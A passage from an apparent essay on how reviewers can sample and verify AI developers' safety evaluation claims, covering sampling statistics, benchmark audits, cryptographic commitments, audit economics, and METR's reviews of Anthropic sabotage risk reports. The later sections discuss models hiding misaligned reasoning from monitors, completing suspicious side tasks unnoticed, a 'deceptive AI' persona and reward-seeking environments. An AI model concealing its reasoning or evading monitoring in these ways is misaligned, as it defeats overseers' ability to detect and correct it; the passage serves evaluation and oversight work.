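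Statisticians measure the loss with a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of transcripts from each task and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, is how strongly errors within a task are correlated. With 30 transcripts per task and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. The 300 transcripts give about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate when a sample contains no errors rises from 1% to roughly 4%.

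Giving every claim an equal chance of selection can also waste effort, because some claims matter much more than others. The reviewer of the constructed submission could instead draw six of the eight load-bearing claims and four of the other 32. A false load-bearing claim would then have a 75% chance of full scrutiny instead of 25%, but the chance for any other claim would halve to 12.5%. If the submission's two false claims were both among those 32, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 44% to 24%.

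Unequal chances of selection also make it harder to estimate how many claims in the whole submission are false. The reviewer has to count each false claim found as one divided by its chance of selection, so a false load-bearing claim counts as 1.33 false claims and a false ordinary claim counts as eight. One error among the four ordinary claims checked would suggest that eight of the 32 are false, which could easily be far off. The estimate can't account for claims that had no chance of selection, so a reviewer who wants a figure for the whole submission should give every claim at least a small chance.

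### Five random samples under the EU Code

The European Union's guidance for AI developers includes a rule on random samples. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes this guidance, a code published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on samples and concerns the most advanced models.

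Under Measure 7.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories' reports on each model to the European AI Office must include "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation. The stated purpose is to help others interpret the results independently and understand the model's risks. Signatories must also include any transcripts that materially informed the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office later asks for more random samples, they must provide "a sufficiently large number".

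The minimum most naturally means five transcripts per evaluation. Those five can show the prompt's instructions, which tools the model had, and where it gave up. They will also usually reveal a problem that affects a large share of the runs. If the model refused to attempt half of the tasks, five random transcripts would include a refusal 97% of the time. If the choice really is random, the developer also cannot show only its five most flattering runs.

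Five records may be a substantial part of the evidence in a small evaluation. In a biology trial where two of 20 written plans were misgraded, a random sample of five would include at least one misgraded plan 45% of the time.

However, five transcripts are too few to usefully bound the error rate in a large evaluation. If 1% of the scores are wrong, a sample of five will include an error only about 5% of the time, and even if all five are correct, two in five of the evaluation's scores could still be wrong. A developer with 20 evaluations would supply 100 transcripts, which would include at least one error 63% of the time if every evaluation had a 1% error rate. But a reader who found no errors in the 100 would still know very little about any single evaluation.

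The AI Office's right to ask for more is therefore the more useful part of the rule. Measure 7.3 doesn't define "sufficiently large", but going by the table, the Office would need 59 transcripts to detect a 5% error rate and 299 to detect a 1% rate. At ten minutes each, 299 transcripts would take about 50 hours to read, close to the six person-days the constructed example allows for one claim. Records of AI agents working for hours would take much longer.

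### A sample of problems that models often failed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to measure coding ability. Each problem comes with automated tests, and a model solves it only if its code passes all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems. OpenAI chose these because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts at each. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they flagged.

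The audit found material flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem did not specify, such as a function name, and so rejected correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

Looking where models fail is a sensible way to find flaws, but the 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems audited. About 82 of those were flawed, which is 16.4% of the full set of 500. The audit did not cover the other 362, so the share of flawed problems in the full set could be anywhere between 16% and 89%.

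For tests that reject correct solutions, the true figure is probably near the bottom of that range. A model can hardly solve a problem consistently if the tests reject correct answers, unless it has seen what the tests check for. This does happen, and OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The same reasoning doesn't apply to tests that accept wrong solutions. They make a problem look easy, so problems with such tests would tend to be among the 362 that OpenAI left out.

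A random sample of 138 problems could have included both kinds of flaw. If 16.4% of the whole set were flawed, the engineers would have expected to find about 23 flawed problems instead of 82 for the same work. But they could have estimated the overall rate at roughly 11% to 22%. Which sample is better depends on whether the reviewer wants to find flaws or measure how common they are.

The audit is also a reason not to expect full scrutiny to catch every flaw. Three experts independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, but at least 82 flawed problems remained.

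OpenAI next audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks and that people reviewed only those. Engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

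That estimate depends on how many broken tasks the filter missed, and OpenAI reports no check of the 445 tasks the filter did not flag. Reviewing 59 of them at random would have tested this with little effort. If all 59 had been sound, the engineers could have said with 95% confidence that no more than about 20 of the 445 were broken, which would have put their total at no more than about 37% of the benchmark.

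### Who should draw the sample

A developer that draws its own sample of transcripts can keep drawing new ones until it likes the result, without altering any transcripts. If 1% of the transcripts have wrong scores, about 1 in 20 random samples of 299 transcripts will contain none of them. A developer that drew 20 samples would have a 64% chance of getting at least one with no wrong scores, which it could then present as random. The reviewer should therefore draw the sample, using numbers that the developer can't predict. Under Measure 7.3 of the *Code of Practice*, the developer supplies the samples, and the measure doesn't specify how to draw them.

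The developer still holds the records, so it has to commit to their contents before the draw. It can do this by numbering every transcript and computing a hash of each, a short code that changes if even one character of the transcript changes. The developer sends the reviewer the hashes, the scores and the scoring rule. The reviewer then draws numbers at random, requests those transcripts, and recomputes their hashes to check that they match. A missing transcript should count as an error, since otherwise the developer could hide unfavorable transcripts by claiming to have lost them.

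If the developer learned the random numbers first, it could correct the scores of only the chosen transcripts. The scoring rule needs the same protection, because changing it can change the result even when the transcripts stay the same. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating.

Papers on related problems describe similar precautions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that an agency using AI to assess grant applications sign a document identifying the approved model, rubric and prompt. The agency would put the document in a public log when it adopts the policy, so that it could not change the rules retroactively. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a "commit-reveal" protocol for benchmark scores, in which participants lock in their answers before anyone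 reveals the hidden information. In its pilot study, AI judges changed some of their scores after the reveal, which supports keeping the scorers blind as well.

Hashes cannot show that the list is complete. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research on an AI company that tested 27 private variants of its model on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. A reviewer who sampled only that variant's records would have found nothing wrong. Counting transcripts helps a little. For example, 64 attempts at each of 138 problems should leave 8,832 transcripts. To find runs the developer never mentioned, a reviewer would have to compare the list with logs of computer use, which probably requires the kind of access that embedded evaluators have.

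### What verifiable evaluation adds

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed a transcript since the developer finalized the list, but not that the transcript came from the model being evaluated. Several groups are trying to verify where transcripts came from by having the computer itself produce evidence of what it ran.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype around a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory and can sign a statement of which software it has loaded. The developer uploads its model and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset, and this record goes into a public log. Users can later check that the model they are using is the one that was tested, which would help with the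 problem of evaluators testing a slightly different version from the one released.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small Llama model, compressed to fit into memory, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $0.12 for an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics processor. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, so a certified score for the compressed model would not have been accurate for the uncompressed one. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer hardware could reduce the overhead to about five times.

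In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed confidential evaluation at scale as a research priority, and their example involved only a small language model. By November, Trask and colleagues had tested a commercial Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. The prompts came from a private reserve that no model had processed before, and staff at AVERI decrypted and graded the outputs. AVERI kept the prompts secret from Google, which kept its model weights secret.

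Secret prompts are valuable because a model that has seen a test in training can score well without having the skill the test measures. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce either the original solution or specific wording from some SWE-bench Verified problems.

In Google's pilot, AVERI still had to trust the company it was testing. The team could not open all of the model's code to inspection, which AVERI accepted, and Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's statement. Many of the paper's authors work for Google, and the paper reports no scores. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than the extra computing.

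A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the enclave's manufacturer. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) defines such a proof as a technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues used these proofs to show that a model with secret weights achieves its stated scores on public inputs.

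Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that the cost is prohibitive for the largest models. He examined four large AI and cloud vendors and found that three offer evaluation services, none of which signs its results cryptographically. He classes signed results among technologies that are roughly five to ten years away. That may be too pessimistic for enclaves, since Google's pilot came only two months later, but it seems reasonable for zero-knowledge proofs.

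Either method can establish that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not whether the test was any good. An enclave would have certified scores on SWE-bench Verified even though some of its tests were flawed, and engineers would still have had to read the problems to notice the flaws.

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues releases a single aggregated result, so it would not have given those engineers much to read. An enclave could instead publish a hash of every transcript as the test runs. This would lock each record when it is created, and the reviewer could then draw a random sample from a list that the developer had no chance to edit.

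## How developers may respond to the way claims are selected

Locking the test records before a reviewer draws a sample stops the developer from changing them afterwards. The developer still decides what to test, what to claim and how to word each claim, and can make those decisions with the reviewer's habits in mind.

If the developer in the constructed example can guess which ten of its 40 claims the reviewer will examine, it can have its best staff recheck those ten and leave the other 30 to whoever is free. This need not be dishonest, because a team with a deadline will prepare for the questions it expects. The ten claims may well become more reliable. But if the reviewer finds no errors in them, readers can infer little about the other 30, which got less care.

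A developer can also make a weak claim vague. "The model gives novices no meaningful help" is hard to refute, since the developer can reply that any help a reviewer finds isn't meaningful. A specific claim, such as "Novices with the model scored at most five points higher than the control group", is easier to refute. A reviewer can ask the developer which result would show that a claim is wrong. If the developer can't name one, the sentence should not count as a claim.

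A developer can make each claim less likely to be examined by adding trivial ones. If reviewers draw ten claims at random from 40, each has a 25% chance of full scrutiny. Adding 40 trivial claims lowers that to 12.5%. Reviewers can prevent this by drawing separately from the claims that the main conclusions depend on, so that extra claims elsewhere don't affect those claims' chance of being selected.

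### When overstating a claim pays

A simple inspection model shows how much checking it takes to deter a developer. Overstating a claim brings a gain G, such as an earlier release, if nobody finds out. The reviewer selects the claim with probability p, and scrutiny exposes the error with probability d. A developer that is caught loses the gain and also pays a penalty L. On average, overstating the claim is therefore worth:

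(1 − p·d)·G − p·d·L

It does not pay if this is zero or less, which is the same as:

p·d·(L + G) ≥ G

If the gain from overstating a claim is 1, the penalty is 4 and scrutiny finds 60% of errors, the probability p that a claim is examined must be at least one third to remove the developer's expected gain. Examining 10 of 40 claims at random makes p only 25%, so the developer still expects to gain 0.25 from overstating a claim. The reviewer would have to examine 14 claims to reach the threshold, which takes 84 person-days instead of 60.

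Better access could achieve the same thing. If the reviewer found 80% of the errors in the claims they examined, instead of 60%, examining ten claims would be just enough. If poor access cut that rate to 20%, they would have to examine all 40.

Deterrence also depends on whether the penalty applies to each claim or to the whole submission. With a separate penalty for each false claim, a developer that profits from overstating one claim profits 40 times as much from overstating all 40. If the developer instead lost every gain in the submission after a single exposed error, and also received one penalty of 4, then with ten random checks overstating two claims would be most profitable. Overstating five or more would lose money on average, so random checks can deter widespread exaggeration while leaving a small amount profitable.

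The model assumes that the developer knows which claims it is overstating. Many errors in safety testing are probably honest, and a penalty can't deter a mistake that nobody has noticed. A penalty can still encourage care if G stands for the time a team saves by not double-checking its work.

### Weak penalties

The amount of checking needed rises steeply as the penalty falls. The table shows how many of the 40 claims a reviewer would have to draw at random, with the gain held at 1.

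| Penalty | Claims to examine if scrutiny finds 60% of errors | If it finds 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 |
| 1 | 34 | 25 |
| 0.5 | Not even 40 would be enough | 34 |
| 0 | Not even 40 would be enough | Not even 40 would be enough |

Voluntary reviews probably belong near the bottom of this table. The reviewer cannot fine the developer or stop a release, so the penalty is mostly bad publicity and some loss of trust. A few weeks' lead over a rival could easily outweigh that penalty. If the developer can also block publication, as Anthropic can with SecureBio's current review, there may be almost no penalty.

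If there is no penalty for overstating a claim, a developer that is caught ends up no worse off than if it had been honest, so the incentive to overstate disappears only if detection is certain. A reviewer in this position can do more by reducing the gain from overstating than by adding a few checks, for example by withholding public credit for a claim until someone has confirmed it. Reviewers can also insist on the right to publish what they find, which raises the penalty without requiring more person-days.

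### Publishing the best of many attempts

Selective submission is harder to deter because every record the reviewer sees may be accurate. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. The 27 private variants mentioned earlier were Meta's, counted between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. In the same period, the researchers found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

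Choosing the best score inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on which users and questions a model happens to get. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

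The scores of the identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. A developer allowed to keep the higher score benefits from that noise. If the standard error is 10 points, the higher of two identical models' scores will on average be about 6 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Many of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. But the statistical argument doesn't depend on their account of Meta, and anyone the site allowed to submit two copies of a model could repeat the experiment.

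For safety claims, the lowest score is often the most flattering. A developer could run a biology test with five prompts and three sets of tools, then report the combination that made the model look least capable. A reviewer who read every transcript behind that score would find nothing wrong, so d in the inspection model would be close to zero. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score and limit private testing, for instance to three variants per company at a time. The equivalent for a safety review would be a list of every version and test configuration the developer tried. The developer should start the list before it sees any results.

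### What economic theory says about whom to check

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s as "costly state verification". In the standard case, a lender cannot see a borrower's profits without paying for an audit. If the lender must decide in advance which reports will trigger an audit, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The borrower owes a set amount, and the lender audits only borrowers who say they can't pay it, since those who pay in full owe nothing more, whatever their profits.

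For AI, this suggests that reviewers should spend more time on reassuring claims than on admissions of danger, except when a developer exaggerates what its model can do to impress customers.

Checking claims at random can work better than choosing them by a fixed rule. For income taxes, economists have proved that under very general conditions the authorities should audit some returns at random and reward people whose returns are found to be truthful. AI reviewers rarely have money for rewards, but a developer might value a published confirmation.

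These results rely on payments. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies what to do without them. Someone has a single prize to give, and several candidates want it. Each privately knows how much good it would do to give them the prize. The best method names a favoured candidate and a threshold. If everyone else claims a value below the threshold, the favoured candidate gets the prize and the giver checks nobody. Otherwise, the giver checks whoever made the highest claim and awards them the prize only if the claim holds up.

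Suppose a foundation has one grant, laboratory A is the favourite, and the threshold is 70. If B claims 50 and C claims 60, A gets the grant. If C claims 85 and A claims 75, the foundation checks C. If C has exaggerated, it loses only the grant, which corresponds to a penalty of zero in the inspection model. The method still works because the foundation checks the winning claim for certain, with a test that always reveals the truth, before it awards the grant.

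Two other models add limits that reviewers will recognise. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) models an auditor who can check only some of the people who want a share of the resources. To keep people honest, the best policy combines "targeted random audits" with allocations that differ from the ideal. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models a prize-giver who can impose only a limited penalty on a winner who lied. With few candidates, the highest claim wins, but the rules cap claims. With many, the prize goes to a random member of a shortlist that includes everyone above a threshold and some people below it. Both rules reduce the gain from an extreme claim.

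Several of the assumptions fail for AI reviews:

- Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that a check settles the matter, but even full scrutiny can miss errors, as it did with SWE-bench Verified.
- The candidates know the truth about themselves, whereas a developer may not know how capable its model would be with better elicitation.
- The candidates are rivals for one prize. In an AI review, a single developer submits 40 claims and wants the reviewer to accept all of them.
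- The foundation can withhold the grant, but a voluntary reviewer usually cannot hold back a release.

Reviewers therefore can't use the theory to decide which ten claims to pick. It does support checking the claims that benefit the developer most, preferably before the developer gains those benefits, and choosing partly at random.

### Road projects in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested what happens when people know that an audit is certain. He studied 608 Indonesian villages about to build roads with public money. In 283 of them, chosen by randomising whole subdistricts, villagers learned before construction that government auditors would examine the project. In the rest, the chance of an audit was about 4%.

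To estimate how much money went missing, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. The team also surveyed local prices and asked workers about their wages, then compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent. In villages without the promised audit, about 28% of spending on labour and the roads' main materials was missing. The promise of an audit reduced this by roughly eight percentage points. Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit, since villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards.

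Almost 20% of the money was still missing even though p was 100%. The auditors found at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but the problems were mostly missing receipts and ignored procedures, which don't prove theft. Prosecutions were also rare, so the main penalty was that auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years. This fits the inspection model, in which a larger penalty makes the same audit more effective.

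Villages misreported mainly what was hard to check. They reported prices accurately but overstated quantities, and it is much easier to look up the price of gravel than to measure how much of it is in a road. A developer under similar pressure would probably report its scores correctly but skew them through its choices about elicitation or test design.

Some of the misconduct may also have moved to places the auditors did not look. The auditors did not check who worked on the roads, and in audited villages relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project. About 30% of surveyed households had such work. Olken says the evidence for nepotism is suggestive but not definitive, because relatives might have been more reliable workers.

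### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Reviewers respond to incentives too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors reported 93% of plants as meeting the limit for one air pollutant, while independent measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

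The experiment covered 473 plants and changed four things for about half of them:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings. Auditors knew the rate, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the technicians.

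Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by roughly 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting more honest people.

Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this drop, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed because most of the improvement came from the worst polluters.

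Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements would have little effect if a reputation for leniency still brought auditors customers, and a flat fee would have little effect if plants could still choose their auditor.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl predicts the same problem in a market for AI auditors. He criticises proposals for the government to license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get partial protection from liability. His main example is credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans and could switch to a more compliant agency if they disliked a rating. Scholl expects AI auditors competing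 for customers to offer the minimum that the rules require, as quickly and cheaply as possible.

One reply is that a lenient auditor could lose its licence. Scholl answers that the rating agencies had government certification too, and that their penalties came late and never threatened their survival. Another reply is that auditors need a good reputation to keep customers. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited, but Scholl says governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He also doubts that every customer would want a strict auditor, since some of the harm from AI would fall on other people.

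Assigning auditors at random is the most direct response, because it stops developers from choosing lenient ones. Scholl objects that this removes the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. The Gujarat experiment weakens this objection, because its auditors could compete on accuracy without competing for customers. In the second year, the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Reported pollution jumped when this pay scheme began, which suggests that the scheme helped, although no randomised test isolated its effect.

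Paying reviewers for accuracy would be harder in AI than in pollution auditing, where a second technician can measure the same chimney within a couple of weeks. Two biologists may honestly disagree about whether a rubric covers the steps at which novices fail. There are also few qualified reviewers, so a random draw among specialists in biological weapons might include only two or three people.

Parts of the system would transfer more easily. A regulator or an independent fund could choose and pay the reviewer, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of the checks. In a review of ten claims, the second team would recheck two, which would take about 12 more person-days. Having someone other than the developer pay the reviewer would not be enough by itself. METR funds its own work inside Anthropic, but Anthropic still decides whom to let in.

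### What to announce

Reviewers could try to prevent tailoring by keeping their selection criteria secret. This would help at first, but developers see which claims a reviewer asks about and could work out the criteria after a few reviews. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a reviewer who avoids awkward subjects, and checks can't deter developers who don't expect them.

Announcing criteria is useful if the criteria are good, because a developer that knows reviewers always examine elicitation has a reason to do it well. The harm comes from announcing exactly which claims or records reviewers will examine, or when. In Gujarat, auditors scheduled their ordinary visits in advance, and Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could have run its pollution controls harder on those days. The technicians who repeated the measurements arrived unannounced.

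A sensible compromise is for reviewers to publish their selection criteria and the rate of random checks, but choose the claims for random checking only after the developer has finalised its submission. The developer then knows that any claim might receive full scrutiny, but not which ones will.

The inspection model helps explain why people often propose mixing targeted and random selection. Suppose a developer gains 1 unit by overstating a claim that the main conclusion depends on, gains 0.1 units by overstating any other claim, and loses 4 units if the reviewer catches either kind of overstatement. The reviewer can examine ten of the 40 claims and catches 60% of the errors in those ten.

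| How the reviewer picks ten claims | Chance for each load-bearing claim (33% needed) | Chance for each other claim (about 4% needed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten at random | 25% | 25% |
| All eight load-bearing claims and two others the developer can predict | 100% | 0% for the remaining 30 |
| All eight load-bearing claims and two others at random | 100% | 6% |

Only the last method deters overstatement across all claims. Two random checks are enough to deter it in 32 minor claims because the developer gains so little from overstating each one. This requires reviewers to penalize a false minor claim as heavily as a false major one, which may be difficult in practice. If the penalty for a false minor claim were a tenth as large, like the gain, each minor claim would again need a one-in-three chance of selection.

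The reviewer also has to keep the promise to check at random. Once the submission arrives, the two random claims will often look dull, and the reviewer may be tempted to spend those 12 person-days on something suspicious. A developer that expects this will ignore the announced rate. Tax authorities have the same problem, because auditing people who are already honest for fear of an audit looks like a waste of money. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government can in theory solve this by delegating audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly visible totals. A review team could similarly give the random checks to someone whose job is to complete a fixed number of them, whether or not they turn up errors.

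## What three published reviews examined and left unexamined

METR has published three reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. In each report, Anthropic argued that some danger from its models was very low. For each main claim, METR rated whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether its reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. METR also described its process in enough detail to show roughly which claims it pursued and which it mostly just read. It doesn't mention choosing any claims at random.

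### Ten assumptions and one interview

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) is about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The review rates 16 claims, three of which are conclusions. Ten others concern nine routes to catastrophe, and one of these is that low risk on every route adds up to low risk overall. The last three are general claims, such as that Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks.

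The review took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its capability thresholds.

Early on, METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that it expected its review to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. Several assumptions concerned the tests, for example that nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly during training. Others concerned the model's written reasoning, for example that training had not penalised it for writing about deception or cheating. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it was not withholding anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous autonomous capabilities.

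A checklist like this does well on two terms of the priority formula: it takes little effort, and it covers assumptions with a large effect on the conclusion. But it has a limited chance of revealing an error because the developer is answering questions about itself. To improve that chance, METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact those volunteers and other employees privately. The two precautions conflict a little, since an employee who has read the answers is no longer available for a blind interview.

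When METR wrote its review, it had managed to interview only one employee, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with Anthropic's answers. One interview is a weak check. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew about a problem, interviewing one randomly chosen employee would have a 20% chance of reaching someone who knew, and interviewing ten would have about an 89% chance. Volunteers are not a random sample, so the real chances could be higher or lower.

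METR published the ten assumptions, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

### Five follow-up requests

After reading the unredacted report and the checklist answers, METR asked for more detail on five subjects.

| What METR asked about | What Anthropic provided | How far METR could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring systems | Evidence from its own checks | METR considered testing the monitors on its own dataset but decided that the data was a poor match |
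| A "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model | Evidence about the persona | METR reports no test of its own |
| Growth in effective compute between models | Some of its method, and later more detail | METR could not directly verify the estimates |
| Training pressure on the model's written reasoning | A correction to its first answer | METR relied on Anthropic's own investigation |
| Whistleblowing about the risk report | A statement that nobody had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage | METR relied on Anthropic's statement |

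Effective compute is an estimate of how much computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. It matters here because Anthropic based its argument partly on Opus 4's similarity to earlier models.

The question about training pressure had the clearest effect. Pressure to leave out suspicious thoughts makes a model's written reasoning weaker evidence of its intentions. In its checklist answer, Anthropic said it had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the risk report and later published information on the subject in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

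This correction affected METR's view of one of Anthropic's general claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might learn not to write down misaligned goals, especially if its training had included some pressure to hide them. METR classed this as a significant issue and only "mostly" agreed with the claim.

Anthropic's first answer was probably an honest mistake, which makes the rest of the checklist more worrying. The company knows more about its own training than anyone else, yet it corrected its answer only after someone asked again. METR chose the five subjects deliberately, so one correction in five requests doesn't give an error rate for the other answers. But the correction does show that a developer's confirmation is not enough to verify an assumption.

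### More questions in less time

For the March 2026 review, METR had about four weeks between receiving a draft and publication. Anthropic now argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates 15 claims: two conclusions, nine claims about the routes to catastrophe, and four general claims. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, some of which led to several rounds of messages. Its account of the process doesn't mention a checklist or staff interviews, so this review probably relied more on written answers than the October one did.

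One set of answers concerned the model's training environments, which are simulated tasks with a score for success. An environment that rewards gaining power might teach a model to seek power elsewhere. Anthropic ran an automated scan for such rewards, but METR at first considered the lack of information about the results a significant issue. Anthropic then shared more details privately and revealed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. It had done a basic human review of those environments to check that they did not seem more worrying than the rest. METR said this substantially reduced its uncertainty, and the whole exchange led it to downgrade the issue to minor.

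The human review was sensible because the missing 4% was not a random sample. Whatever made the scan fail on those environments, such as an unusual format, might also have made them different in ways that mattered, so good results from the other 96% couldn't be assumed to apply to them. But METR doesn't report reading any of the environments itself, so for the 4% it relied on Anthropic's account of its own check.

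METR had doubts about the other 96% too. It thought the scan's prompt should describe more explicitly what the scoring in each environment rewards. It recommended that Anthropic use several different AI models for such scans, have people verify their judgements, and try to fool its own review processes to see what they miss. METR's *Featured Research* page lists an exercise of this kind on Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, dated two weeks after the review.

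Anthropic reported how well Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, then told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the report's other experiments. That response seems right, but METR's ratings table has no place to record doubt about the whole report.

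### The same survey, reviewed twice

Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether improvements to the model's tools and setup could make it a drop-in replacement within three months. Three initially said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. After following up with those five, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could become a replacement in that time.

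In March, METR objected that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have pressured the five employees. It still accepted that all five had changed their answers to negative. METR found a significant issue with the reasoning for the general claim this survey supported, but rated the information behind the claim "Sufficient".

METR examined the survey again in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this time with the survey questions and more details of the follow-up. Anthropic now disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered that the model fell short of the threshold, and said this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would therefore have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer the question.

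METR's March review repeated a factual error Anthropic had made about the survey, in a passage criticising that survey. The reviewers had thought carefully about whether the answers were good evidence but had not confirmed what the answers were. Someone who compared the 16 final responses with the summary could have found the mistake quickly. Even in May, METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

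The list of questions also showed that the lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR classed this as a significant issue. It also noted that employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to rule a capability threshold in or out, and that one heading was about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR raised none of these points in March.

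### Rejecting the evidence and accepting the conclusion

METR's May review covered only the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI systems that automate research and development. METR stated that it had not reviewed the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. It also said that it chose the five claims in its ratings table itself to represent the "major pillars of the argument", and that it paraphrased or combined some of them.

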